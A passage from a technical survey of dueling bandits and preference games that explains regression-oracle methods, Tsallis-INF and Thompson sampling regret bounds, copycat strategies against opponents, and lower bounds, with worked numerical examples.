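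The T^(2/3) bound is worse than √T because the learner separates exploration from use. During exploration it keeps duelling options that the data already show to be bad, and afterwards it ignores the results of its duels. SparringEXP4.P learns from every duel while it shifts towards better policies. In the example with a million rounds, the T^(2/3) expression is about 87,000, compared with 15,000 for SparringEXP4.P.

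Separate exploration has a practical advantage, however. Dudík and colleagues point out that large companies' systems often can't adjust exploration as results come in, and uniform exploration needs no adjustment. But the guarantees of SparringFPL and ProjectedGD require random contexts and matrices, whereas SparringEXP4.P's guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses them.

These results left an open problem: can an algorithm have regret of order √T and also be practical for a huge set of policies?

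### Predicting preferences with a regression oracle

Saha and Krishnamurthy showed that it can if the function f*, which maps each context x to its average preference matrix, belongs to a class F that the learner knows in advance. This assumption is called realisability. In a linear class, for example, the margin between two options is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. Unlike Π, which contains the policies the learner might follow, F contains possible models of users' preferences.

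An online regression oracle replaces the classification oracle. Given a context and two options, it predicts the result of the duel as a number between −1 and 1, and then receives the actual result. Over T rounds, its total squared error exceeds that of the best function in F by at most a known amount, RegSq(T). Under realisability, the total squared difference between its predictions and the true margins is also at most RegSq(T), on average. RegSq(T) is at most 2 ln|F| for a finite class and of order d log(T/d) for linear models, so it grows at most logarithmically with T.

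Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, MinMaxDB, adapts a method for ordinary contextual bandits from Foster and Rakhlin's *Beyond UCB* (2020). Each round has four steps:

1. The learner sees the context, and the oracle predicts the margin for every pair of options. These predictions form a matrix Y.
2. The learner finds probabilities p such that, for every option a,

   Σ_b Y(a,b) p(b) + 2/(γ p(a)) ≤ 5K/γ.

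3. It draws both options independently from p and lets them duel.
4. It gives the result to the oracle.

γ is fixed for the whole run and is larger for longer runs. The first term in the condition is the predicted margin by which a beats p, so no option may have a large predicted advantage over p. The second term is large when p(a) is small, so p(a) can be small only if a is predicted to lose to p by a large margin. Suppose the oracle predicts that A beats B and C by 0.5 each and that B and C tie. With γ = 100, probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.05 each for B and C meet the condition. With γ = 1,000, the learner can explore less, and probabilities of 0.99 for A and 0.005 each for B and C meet it.

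Suitable probabilities always exist, by an argument like the proof that a von Neumann winner exists. The condition has to hold for every option, which is the same as holding on average for every mixture q of options. By the minimax theorem, it is enough to find a good p for each q separately, and the learner can set p equal to q. The expected margin of q against itself is zero, and the second terms average to 2K/γ. The difference between 2K and 5K lets the learner mix in a little uniform play, which keeps every probability above zero. Finding p is a convex problem with K unknowns, which a computer can solve quickly.

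The regret bound compares predicted margins with true ones. A reply q can do better than predicted only if the predictions are wrong. They are most likely to be wrong about options that p rarely plays, because the oracle gets little data about those. But for these options the second term is large, so the condition limits their predicted margins most strictly. The calculation shows that the best reply to p gains at most

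5K/γ + (γ/2) × (average squared error of the prediction for the duel).

Summing over T rounds gives 5KT/γ + γ RegSq(T)/2. With the best choice of γ, the regret is at most

√(10 K T RegSq(T)).

This bound is of order √(KT ln|F|) for a finite class and √(dKT log(T/d)) for linear models. It also applies to best-response regret, where the benchmark can change its reply in every round and need not follow any policy in Π.

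For linear models, Saha and Krishnamurthy also describe a simpler method from research on multi-step games. It raises each side's estimated margins by an allowance for uncertainty, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The learner then draws a pair of options from a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution under which neither side would gain by committing in advance to one fixed option. The regret is of order d√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. This is better than MinMaxDB's bound when there are fewer features than options.

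### The price of realisability

Even when the assumption is true, using a class F that covers every possible preference matrix can make the regret bound much larger. Without contexts, such a class gives MinMaxDB a regret bound of about √(K³T), which is K times the bound for sparring.

The larger risk is that the assumption is false. Suppose every model in F ignores the device in the example with phones and desktops. The best such model predicts the average margins, which form a cycle, so MinMaxDB ends up close to the equal lottery. The best replies, A on phones and B on desktops, beat this lottery by 0.2 on average, so best-response regret grows as 0.2T.

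In this example the lottery still ties with every policy that ignores the device. In general, if F is wrong, MinMaxDB has no guarantee even against a small set of simple policies, whereas SparringEXP4.P's bound holds for any Π and any preferences. Saha and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that low best-response regret is impossible in general without realisability, although low regret against a set of policies is always achievable. In support of their approach, they cite experiments with ordinary contextual bandits in which methods based on squared error seemed to work better.

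Ordinary contextual bandits have efficient algorithms that achieve √T regret without assuming realisability. According to Simchi-Levi and Xu's *Bypassing the Monster* (2020), the first, from 2011, needed about T⁶ calls to a classification oracle, and a successor from 2014 needed about √T. These algorithms rely on estimating every policy's regret to within about 1/√t after t rounds.

Saha and Krishnamurthy show that making such estimates adds too much regret when the learner only sees duels. Suppose A always beats B, A ties with C, and B beats C by a small unknown margin ε. To find out how good C is, the learner has to measure ε, which it can only do by duelling B against C. Each of these duels adds 1/2 to the regret, because A would have beaten B. If ε is about 1/√T, measuring it takes on the order of T duels, so the regret is proportional to T. This rules out the usual method of proof, but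 some other efficient algorithm might still achieve √T regret without realisability.

Two results from 2026 make this seem more plausible, though neither solves the problem. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses nearly the same three-option example and overcomes the difficulty when there are no contexts. Its algorithm works in blocks of rounds, each twice as long as the last. After each block it estimates the payoff matrix, solves the estimated game with an extra term that keeps every probability above zero, and plays the solution throughout the next block. The duality gap of the current strategies shrinks as 1/√t, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on K. The proof relies on each option's probability changing by only a limited factor from one block to the next.

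*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) allows contexts and a huge set of policies, but its learner observes losses chosen by an adversary instead of duels. Using an oracle that finds the lowest total loss of any policy, its algorithm achieves regret of order √(KT ln|Π|), apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier oracle-based methods had T^(2/3) regret at best. Like SparringFPL, the algorithm adds random noise to the policies' scores, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of every policy's regret.

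This algorithm's guarantee does not cover sparring between two copies of it. The guarantee requires the adversary to fix all the losses before play begins, but in sparring each copy's losses depend on what the other has learned so far. The learner also needs additional samples of contexts. If the guarantee could be extended to losses that respond to earlier play, sparring would achieve √T regret without assuming realisability.

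### Offline oracles and models that allow cycles

An online regression oracle must predict well on any sequence of duels and learn from each one immediately, which is often impractical for complex models. Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, instead use an offline oracle, which fits a model to a fixed set of data, as most machine-learning software does. They do not assume that a Condorcet winner exists. They prove best-response regret bounds of order K√T for K options and √(dT) for a continuous range of options, both up to logarithmic factors.

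Offline oracles can also reduce computation. The algorithm in *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) needs only about log T oracle calls for ordinary contextual bandits with large sets of options, or about log log T if T is known in advance. Both kinds of regression oracle still require a class of models that can represent the preferences.

One such class allows cycles while using few parameters. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes each option in each context by a list φ of d features. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The probability that a beats b depends on φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b), where Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix of low rank. Two features are enough for rock-paper-scissors. If the three moves are equally spaced around the unit circle and Θ has rows (0, 1) and (−1,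 0), the value for each pair is the sine of the angle from one move to the other, so each move beats the next one around the circle.

The learner estimates Θ and plays the equilibrium of the estimated game, without deliberate exploration. Its regret is of order d²√(T/C), up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how well the options' features cover all directions. If the options hardly differ in some direction, C is close to zero and the bound is useless. Adding a suitable penalty to the game reduces the regret's growth to log² T but changes the equilibrium the learner aims for.

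*Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (2026) covers zero-sum games in general and uses a different model, in which the payoff of each pair of moves is a linear function of the context, with separate coefficients for each pair. This model is more flexible, but the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of moves. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) also allow cyclic preferences and assume realisability.

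Other recent work rules out cycles within a context. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) assumes that each option has a hidden reward in each context and that the chance of winning depends on the difference between two rewards. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) makes the same kind of assumption without contexts. With hidden rewards, the policy that picks the highest-reward option in every context beats or ties all others. A lottery is then necessary only if Π leaves this policy out, for instance because the learner can't distinguish users with different tastes.

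## Faster learning when the winner is pure or uses few options

For every preference matrix, sparring with Exp3 has a regret bound that grows as √(KT ln K). This bound can't be improved much in the worst case, but most matrices are easier. If the winner uses three of a hundred options, a learner should be able to discard the other 97 and then learn about as fast as if it had started with only those three. Winners often use few options. None of the million matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled had a winner that used more than five. The three algorithms below have instance-dependent bounds, whose constants depend on the particular matrix and not only on K and T.

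### SPAR2: eliminating options while the rest spar

Balsubramani and colleagues gave the first bounds of this kind that don't require a Condorcet winner. Their algorithm is SPAR2, for "sparse sparring". As Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe it, two copies of Exp3 spar on the options that remain, and the learner uses the results to estimate the preference matrix, with a confidence interval for each margin. The learner eliminates an option once no preference matrix within the intervals has a von Neumann winner that uses it.

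An option that loses to all the others is easy to eliminate. It is never in the winner's support, because the winner ties with every option in its support, and a lottery that includes any other option would beat this one. To rule it out, the learner only needs to know which option wins each duel.

Ruling out other options requires accurate margins. In the five-option matrix of Dudík and colleagues, the winner mixes options 1, 2 and 3 equally and beats option 5 by only 0.017. If every margin could be off by 0.008, some matrix within the intervals would have a winner that uses option 5, so the margins must be estimated to within about 0.007. The standard error of a margin after n duels is at most 1/√n, so two standard errors shrink to 0.007 after roughly 80,000 duels per pair. Six pairs matter here, so ruling out option 5 takes nearly half a million duels.

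The analysis assumes that the von Neumann winner is unique. A unique winner strictly beats every option outside its support, so the learner always has a margin to detect. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that if the equilibrium is unique, errors smaller than some tolerance ρ leave the support unchanged. The learner doesn't need accurate estimates of the margins between options outside the support. Without uniqueness, the learner might have to decide whether a tie is exact, which no number of duels can settle.

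If the unique winner has s options in its support, SPAR2's regret is at most of order

√(sT) + C(P),

ignoring logarithms, where C(P) depends on the preference matrix but not on T. Busa-Fekete and colleagues state this bound for external regret. Regret against the winner is even smaller in the long run. Once only the support is left, the winner ties with every remaining option, and this regret stops growing.

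### Tsallis-INF: a slower way to give up on an option

*Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, never eliminates an option. It keeps the same kind of loss estimates as Exp3 but uses a different formula to turn them into probabilities. Ito and colleagues let two copies of it play each other.

Let L(a) again be the estimated total loss of option a. A lost duel now adds 2/pₜ(a) instead of 1/pₜ(a), because Ito and colleagues measure losses in margins. In round t, each side chooses the probabilities p that minimise

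Σₐ p(a) L(a) − (2/ηₜ) Σₐ √p(a), with ηₜ = 1/(2√t).

The first sum alone would put all the probability on the option with the smallest estimated loss. The second is the regulariser, which rewards spreading the probability out. Setting the derivative to zero gives

pₜ(a) = 4t / (L(a) + z)²,

where z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer can find it with a few steps of trial and error.

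Exp3's probabilities fall exponentially as losses accumulate, whereas Tsallis-INF's fall only with the inverse square of those losses. Suppose that after 10,000 rounds one option has averaged 0.2 more loss per round than the leader. Tsallis-INF still plays it about 0.8% of the time. Exp3 with the same learning rate would play it about 0.005% of the time, too rarely to reliably detect a mistaken estimate of that option.

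The square also leads to log T regret. If an option trails by Δ per round, L(a) is about Δt, so its probability is about 4/(Δ²t). Adding this up over T rounds gives about (4/Δ²) ln T plays. Each play adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about (4/Δ) ln T. This calculation ignores random errors in the estimates, but the result has the same form as the best possible regret when there is a Condorcet winner.

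### The bound in self-play

For a preference matrix, let s be the number of options in the winner's support, and add up the inverse margins by which the winner w beats the others:

ω = Σ 1/P(w,b), over all options b outside the support.

Ito and colleagues' bound for general zero-sum games contains the term √(T(|I| + |J| − 2)), where |I| and |J| are the sizes of the two players' supports. In a preference game both equal s, so each side's regret is at most of order

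√(2(s − 1)T) + 2ω log(KT/ω²).

If s = 1, the square-root term disappears and the rest of the bound grows as log T. Saha and Gaillard had already obtained a similar bound for that case, also with Tsallis-INF.

The algorithm is much simpler than SPAR2 and, unlike SPAR2, does not require the winner to be unique. If there are several winners, s is the size of the largest support. The bound also holds for each side separately, and neither side needs to know what the other played.

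### The self-bounding argument

The guarantee for Tsallis-INF against a fixed slot machine doesn't apply here, because each side's opponent keeps changing. Ito and colleagues start instead from a bound that holds against any opponent. For any option k, one side's expected regret is at most

C Σₜ (1/√t) Σ √pₜ(b), where the inner sum runs over all options b except k.

They prove this with C = 19. The bound is small if the side concentrates on k, and the proof shows that the game itself forces both sides to concentrate on the support. For a preference matrix, the argument can be sketched in four steps:

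1. Choose k in the support. In each round, the square roots for the other s − 1 support options add up to at most √(s − 1). Since the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T, these options contribute at most 2C√((s − 1)T).
2. For an option b outside the support, use the fact that a product is at most the average of the two squares:

   C√(pₜ(b)/t) ≤ P(w,b) pₜ(b)/2 + C²/(2P(w,b) t).

   Summed over rounds and options, the last term is at most (C²/2) ω (1 + ln T).
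3. The term P(w,b) pₜ(b) is exactly what playing b adds to that side's regret against the winner. Averaging over the two sides, the dueling bandit's expected regret against any fixed option is therefore at most

   2C√((s − 1)T) + R_w/2 + (C²/2) ω (1 + ln T),

   where R_w is the expected regret against the winner.
4. But R_w is itself an average of regrets against fixed options, so it obeys the same bound. Moving R_w/2 to the other side shows that R_w is at most twice the remaining terms. Putting this back into step 3 gives

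   4C√((s − 1)T) + C² ω (1 + ln T).

The name "self-bounding" comes from step 4, in which the regret appears on both sides of an inequality. The algorithm can't choose options outside the support in many rounds, because that would create more regret than the bound allows. This argument doesn't limit how often it chooses options inside the support, since w ties with each of them, so the √T term remains.

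The logarithmic term in Ito and colleagues' own bound is slightly sharper, with log(KT/ω²) in place of 1 + ln T.

### Mixed winners that are almost pure

The size of the support is a crude measure of difficulty. A winner that plays one option 98% of the time and two others 1% each has the same support size as an equal lottery over three options. Ito and colleagues therefore prove another bound, which replaces the support size by

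γ = Σₐ √w(a) − 1.

γ is 0 for a pure winner, 0.19 for the lopsided lottery and 0.73 for the equal one. If there are several winners, γ is the largest of their values. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, each side's regret is at most γ√T + (K/c) log T, where c measures how quickly the duality gap grows as the two strategies move away from equilibrium. If strategies far from equilibrium lose only slightly, c is small and the logarithmic term is large.

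They tested this bound on the two-move game in which they had also compared UCB and Exp3. The payoffs to the row player are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 3ε |
| Row 2 | 1 − ε | 2ε |

In the only equilibrium, row 1 has probability 1 − 3ε and column 2 has probability 1 − ε. As ε shrinks, γ falls roughly in proportion to √ε, but c falls in proportion to ε. The regret bound is therefore about √(εT) + 1/ε. The two terms are equal when ε = T^(−1/3), and each is then T^(1/3). With a million rounds, ε is 0.01 and each term is 100, compared with 1,000 for √T.

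Ito and colleagues ran Tsallis-INF 512 times for each of many values of T, adjusting ε each time. On a logarithmic plot, its regret had a slope close to the predicted 1/3 from 100,000 rounds upwards.

A preference cycle can behave the same way. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 by ε, option 3 beats option 1 by ε, and option 2 always beats option 3. The formula for three-option cycles gives w = (1, ε, ε)/(1 + 2ε), which is nearly pure. Since γ is again of order √ε and c of order ε, the bound is about T^(1/3) when ε = T^(−1/3). This is consistent with the √T lower bound for mixed winners, because the hard cases for that bound have weights well away from zero.

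### When the winner is pure

If a single option c beats all the others, the bound for Tsallis-INF is of order Σᵢ log T / P(c,i). Ito and colleagues prove that this bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor in general. For any set of gaps up to 1/4, they construct a game in which every algorithm with reliably low regret has at least this order of regret, even if one learner controls both sides. They note that for preference matrices, the same conclusion already follows from the lower bound of Komiyama and colleagues.

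A pure winner also removes the main weakness of sparring, which is that the strategies in the last round can be far from the winner. The expected duality gap of the strategies in round t shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the matrix. Earlier general results for players who see only their own payoffs gave a rate of t^(−1/6).

The full regret bound has an extra term on its left side, √T times a measure of how far the next strategy is from equilibrium. The two players' regrets against the equilibrium add up to at least zero, so the extra term can be no larger than the right side, which is of order log T when the winner is pure. Dividing by √T shows that the distance shrinks to zero. If the winner is mixed, the right side also contains √T, and the division leaves a constant. The argument then doesn't show that the last round's strategies converge,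 and those of two copies of Exp3 are known to drift.

Tsallis-INF can also identify the winner. If δ is the smallest margin by which c beats another option, then after a number of rounds proportional to (1/δ) Σᵢ 1/P(c,i), c is the option played most often with probability at least 3/4. Repeating the run and taking the most common answer makes an error as unlikely as desired. This can take up to about √K times the best possible number of rounds, but the algorithm that achieves the best possible number has to control both players.

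### Thompson sampling with a whole matrix

Abe and colleagues' version of Thompson sampling draws a random payoff matrix instead of a random average reward for each option. Their algorithm, Nash-TS, controls both players in a zero-sum game whose payoffs include normally distributed noise with a known variance σ²:

1. In the first rounds, it plays every pair of moves once.
2. In each later round, it draws a value for every entry of the matrix. The draw comes from a normal distribution centred on the average payoff observed for that pair, with variance σ²/N after N observations.
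3. It computes an equilibrium of the sampled matrix and draws one move for each player from it.
4. It observes the payoff and updates the entry for that pair.

The sampled matrix is different in every round, and it varies most in the entries that the learner knows least about. After the first rounds, this variation is the only source of exploration.

O'Donoghue and colleagues found that Thompson sampling can fail against an outside opponent, which self-play doesn't have. Abe and colleagues explain that such an opponent can choose its moves so that the learner never finds out the payoffs it needs.

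If the equilibrium is unique, the expected cumulative duality gap of Nash-TS, the sum of the gaps of all the strategies it plays, is at most

A√T + B log(eT) + D,

where A, B and D depend on the game and the noise. A is zero if the equilibrium is pure, and B is zero if it uses every move. In a dueling bandit, half the cumulative duality gap is an upper bound on best-response regret, so this guarantee is stronger than the ones for SPAR2 and Tsallis-INF, which limit external regret.

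The hard part of the proof is to show that the learner gathers enough information. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner that overrates an option plays it and corrects the estimate, but in a game, the sampled equilibrium can be wrong because of a matrix entry that the learner hardly ever plays when following that equilibrium. Abe and colleagues show that in every round the learner has at least a fixed probability of drawing a matrix close enough to the true one. The learner then plays every pair in the true support with at least a fixed probability, so its estimates of those pairs keep improving.

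The two terms come from different kinds of mistakes. The typical error in an entry shrinks as 1/√N, and adding these errors over the rounds in which the learner uses the right support gives √T. Mistakes about which moves belong in the support become rare once the learner has seen the relevant entries about log T times. When the equilibrium is pure, the learner has no probabilities to estimate, so only mistakes about the support remain.

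### The exact coefficient

Most regret bounds in this field hide a constant. For Nash-TS, Abe and colleagues determine it exactly in the limit of large T. If an equilibrium gives equal weight to s moves for each player, the cumulative duality gap divided by √T approaches

4σ √(2s) × (the expected maximum of s independent standard normal numbers).

For s = 3 the expected maximum is 0.85, so the limit is 8.3σ. In general, the limit depends only on the noise and the equilibrium probabilities. Moves outside the support affect only the lower-order terms, no matter how many such moves there are.

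The limit does not depend on the size of the payoffs either. If all the margins in a cycle are halved, errors in the estimates shift the probabilities twice as far, but a shift of a given size lowers the payoff by half as much. In real duels the size of the margins would still have some effect, because a result of ±1 has variance 1 − P(a,b)², so lopsided duels are less noisy.

Uneven weights can make the limit larger, because the learner plays each pair of moves with a frequency equal to the product of their weights and has the least data on the pairs it seldom plays. The random draw in step 2 also raises the coefficient by a factor of √2, because it adds as much variance as the errors in the observed averages. The learner can't leave out the draw, because it is the only form of exploration.

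### Lower bounds and experiments

Abe and colleagues also prove a lower bound for games with K moves per player, where K is at least 4, and payoffs between −R and R. For every algorithm and every T, there is a game with a unique equilibrium that uses all the moves, in which the expected cumulative duality gap is at least

(1/8192) × min{RT/K, σ√(KT log K)}.

With K = 100, R = σ = 1 and a million rounds, this is only about 1.2. The bound shows how fast regret grows, but doesn't realistically estimate its size. It also contains a factor of √(log K) that is absent from Tsallis-INF's worst-case external regret, so in large games keeping the duality gap low is harder than keeping external regret low.

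For pure equilibria, they consider games in which each payoff is the sum of a number for the row and a number for the column. Duels between options with hidden utilities are of this type if each margin is the difference between two utilities. Any algorithm that does well on all such games has a cumulative duality gap that grows at least as fast as

2σ² log T × (the sum, over both players' inferior moves, of 1 divided by the move's gap).

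Some of the games the proof compares are not preference matrices, so a learner that uses the identity P(b,a) = −P(a,b) might achieve a smaller constant.

Abe and colleagues ran Nash-TS for 100,000 rounds on six kinds of games, with 100 runs each and noise of σ = 0.2. They compared it with the algorithm of Hait and colleagues and with the matrix version of UCB from O'Donoghue and colleagues, with UCB applied to both players. At the end, Nash-TS had the smallest average gap on all six, including random games with 25 and 50 moves per player. It beat Hait and colleagues' algorithm by a large margin when the equilibrium was pure or left out some moves, but the two did about equally well when the equilibrium used every move. On the two games with a unique mixed equilibrium, the gap divided by √t approached the predicted limit within the 100,000 rounds.

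One of the six games had several equilibria, a case the theory does not cover. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* presents a variant of Thompson sampling that allows several equilibria, but its bound on the cumulative duality gap is of order T^(3/4).

Nash-TS would need some changes for duels because it treats P(a,b) and P(b,a) as unrelated and assumes normal noise. A natural version would sample only matrices with P(b,a) = −P(a,b) and play the sampled matrix's von Neumann winner on both sides, but the existing proofs do not cover this version.

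### A hundred options, three in the support

In an example with K = 100 options, three form a cycle with margins of 0.5, each of these three beats each of the other 97 by 0.2, and the 97 tie with one another. The von Neumann winner mixes the three equally, so s = 3. It beats each of the other 97 by 0.2, so ω = 97/0.2 = 485.

The table shows the main expressions from the bounds with all unknown constant factors set to 1:

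| Rounds | √(KT), for any matrix | SPAR2: √(sT) | Tsallis-INF: √(2(s − 1)T) | Tsallis-INF: 2ω log(KT/ω²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 8,500 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 billion | 1,000,000 | 173,000 | 200,000 | 21,000 |

A small support makes the square-root term in the regret bound five or six times smaller. After a million rounds, however, the logarithmic term for Tsallis-INF, which comes from finding out which options to ignore, is more than four times as large as the square-root term, and the total bound is no better than √(KT). The logarithmic term remains the larger of the two until about 50 million rounds.

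SPAR2 incurs similar regret, which is included in C(P). Testing a margin of 0.2 with a one-in-a-million chance of error takes about 700 duels. For 97 options that makes about 67,000 duels, and each adds at least 0.1 to the regret against the winner, or 6,700 in total. This is a rough minimum, because the actual test also has to allow for not knowing which three options form the support.

The guarantee is much weaker with the proved constants. With C = 19, the logarithmic term in the self-bounding argument is 361ω(1 + ln T), or about 2.6 million after a million rounds. Regret is at most one per round, so a bound above one million is uninformative here. The ordinary bound for Exp3 is about 61,000 over the same number of rounds.

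Tsallis-INF should do far better than its proved bound, and Ito and colleagues say that a more careful analysis would reduce the bound's constants. If we put the average losses into the two update formulas and ignore random errors, the 97 weak options add about 9,300 to Tsallis-INF's regret against the winner over a million rounds. They add about 23,000 to the regret of Exp3 with its learning rate tuned to a million rounds. By this estimate, Tsallis-INF is better by a factor of about 2.5, rather than the factor of six that the supports suggest.

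For Nash-TS with σ = 1, the exact limit implies that the cumulative duality gap approaches 8.3√T, which is 8,300 after a million rounds and corresponds to a best-response regret of at most about 4,100. These figures include only the leading term. Playing every ordered pair once takes 10,000 rounds and adds about 2,100 in regret before Thompson sampling begins. Each margin then rests on a single duel, so the first sampled matrices are mostly noise. Brandl's result on random margins implies that the winner of a purely random preference matrix with 100 options uses 50 of them on average, so the early strategies would be spread over many weak options.

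In the bound for finite T, the logarithmic coefficient B grows in proportion to s(2K − 2s)(1 + log K²)³ if the geometry of the game is held fixed. For K = 100 and s = 3, this expression is about 620,000. The good results on random games with 50 moves suggest that actual regret is much smaller than the bound, but those games don't have the three-option support of this example.

Tsallis-INF also takes less computing time. It only has to find the number z in each round, while Nash-TS has to solve a new game with 100 moves per player in each of the million rounds. Nash-TS picks both sides from the same sampled matrix, so its guarantee no longer applies if someone else chooses one of them. Tsallis-INF would then lose its instance-dependent bound but keep a regret of order √(KT), however that side is chosen.

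## Playing against an opponent the learner does not control

Suppose an opponent picks the other option in every duel. For example, the learner and the opponent might be two firms that each choose a version of a product every week, and a customer then picks one of the two. The opponent may know the preference matrix, the results of every earlier duel and the probabilities from which the learner is about to draw. Since the value of a preference game is zero, the learner's Nash regret is the expected number of duels it loses minus the expected number it wins. An opponent that knows the matrix can always play the von Neumann winner w, so the learner cannot guarantee better than breaking even.

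Exp3 and Tsallis-INF are already guaranteed to keep the net losses to order √T against any opponent. But they don't take advantage of the matrix staying the same throughout, or of the opponent's choices, which the learner can usually see.

### Copying the opponent

In a preference game, a learner that sees the opponent's options can get by without ever seeing who wins. Feldman, in *A Prescriptive Approach for Playing Games*, describes a copycat strategy that came out of joint work with Kalai and Tennenholtz. If the learner has played A against B ten times and B against A ten times, the results cancel on average, whatever the margin between them is. The strategy tries to keep these two counts equal for every pair. In each round it does the following:

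1. For every pair of options, it computes D(a,b), the number of times the learner has played b against the opponent's a, minus the number of times it has played a against the opponent's b.
2. It treats D as a payoff matrix and plays an optimal mixed strategy for that game.

*Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) extends the strategy to games that move between several states, and its proof also covers the single-state case. The proof tracks the sum of the squares D(a,b)². A duel between two different options a and b changes this sum by 2 − 4D(a,b). Because D(b,a) = −D(a,b), the game D has value zero, so the average of D(a,b) over the learner's draw is never negative. The sum therefore grows by at most 2 per round on average. The net losses are at most half the sum of the absolute values |D(a,b)|, so applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the limit on the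 squares gives a bound of K√(T/2).

For six options and a million rounds, the copycat bound is about 4,200 net losses. The bound for Exp3, which does receive the results, is about 9,300. The copycat bound is smaller for up to 67 options.

The drawback is that the strategy is not designed to win. Against an opponent that always plays the worst option, it plays every other option at most once and then plays the worst option too. Ablin and Cohen also prove a lower bound of order K√T for learners that never see a result, so any faster method has to use the results.

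### Matrix-game UCB

The matrix version of UCB by O'Donoghue and colleagues uses both the results and the opponent's moves. It applies to any zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1, in which the learner has n moves and the opponent has m. Each round has three steps:

1. For every pair of moves, the learner takes the average payoff so far and adds √(2 log(2T²nm)/N), where N is the number of times the pair has come up. A pair that has never come up gets an average of 0 and N = 1.
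2. It computes an optimal mixed strategy for this optimistic matrix.
3. It draws a move from that strategy, then sees the opponent's move and the payoff.

The Nash regret is at most of order √(nmT), up to a logarithmic factor. With high probability, every entry of the optimistic matrix is at least the true payoff, so the matrix's value is at least the true value. The learner's strategy guarantees this value in the optimistic matrix against any opponent. In the real game, it can fall short only by as much as the matrix overestimates the payoffs of the pairs of moves that are played, and the overestimate for a pair shrinks each time that pair is played. The learner can't observe the payoffs of a move the opponent never plays, but those payoffs can't hurt the learner either.

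For a preference matrix, √(nmT) is K√T, the same order as for the copycat strategy, but the constants are much worse. With six options and a million rounds, the published bound is well over 100,000 net losses. The algorithm does better than this in practice, and it outperformed Exp3 in experiments on random matrices.

Optimism matters because the learner doesn't know the value of the game. O'Donoghue and colleagues show this with a game in which Thompson sampling fails. The opponent always plays its second move, so the learner gets 0 from its first move and −1 from its second. Against the opponent's first move, the learner's first move would give 1, but the learner knows only that this payoff is either 1 or −1, and it never sees the opponent play that move. Half the time, its random draw gives −1. The sampled game then has a value of −1/2, and the optimal strategy is to play both moves with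 equal probability. The learner therefore plays its losing second move in a quarter of all rounds, however long the game continues.

This can't happen in a preference game if every sampled matrix satisfies P(b,a) = −P(a,b). Every sampled game then has value zero, so the learner never plays a strategy that loses on average in the sampled game. Its true expected loss is at most the error in the margins of the pairs compared, as in the proof for UCB. The same reasoning applies to a learner that plays the von Neumann winner of its current estimates, without any optimism. Its net losses are at most of order K√T, up to logarithmic factors, against every opponent.

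### Why standard methods lose √T

Maiti and colleagues asked whether these methods do better than √T when the game is easy, and found that they do not. One of their examples has two moves per player and large differences between the payoffs to the learner, who picks the row:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

The learner's optimal strategy plays row 1 with probability 2/3, which yields 1/2 on average against either column. The opponent's optimal strategy plays each column with probability 1/2, and either row then yields 1/2 on average.

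Hedge is a relative of Exp3 for learners that see what every one of their moves would have paid. Against an opponent who plays both columns equally, the two rows look equally good, so Hedge plays each of them half the time on average. If the opponent instead plays column 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, row 1 pays 1/2 + ε/2 and row 2 pays 1/2 − ε, so an equal mixture of the rows pays only 1/2 − ε/4. When ε = 1/(100√T), T rounds are too few for the learner to detect the change, and its total payoff falls about √T/400 below T/2. This loss is only 2.5 over a million rounds, but the example is meant to show how the loss grows with T. It applies to every algorithm that reacts only to the payoffs of its own moves and ignores which column produced them.

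The same weakness appears when preferences form a cycle. With margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the von Neumann winner is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). If the opponent plays this lottery, all three options tie and Hedge plays each a third of the time. But playing the options equally often loses to option 2 by about 0.07, so an opponent who plays option 2 slightly more often than the von Neumann winner does gains an amount of order √T.

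Playing the equilibrium of the estimated matrix fails for a different reason. After t rounds the estimates are off by about 1/√t, and so is the strategy. An opponent who knows the matrix and always gives the best reply gains about 1/√t in that round, which adds up to order √T over T rounds. The learner suffers this loss even if it sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix after every round. Maiti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the loss if it learns only from such copies and ignores the opponent's moves. The two nearly identical cycles that gave the √T lower bound for sparring imply the same for preference games.

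Matrix-game UCB records the opponent's moves only to count observations. In one example, the payoffs are 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy for about half of the run. Some pairs of moves then come up four times as often as others and get smaller bonuses. The unequal bonuses make the learner's probability of playing row 1 too low by about √(log T/T). The opponent then switches to best replies. The bonuses change so slowly that the error lasts for a fixed fraction of the run, and the total loss is of order √(T log T), even if the payoffs have no noise.

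### The case against external regret

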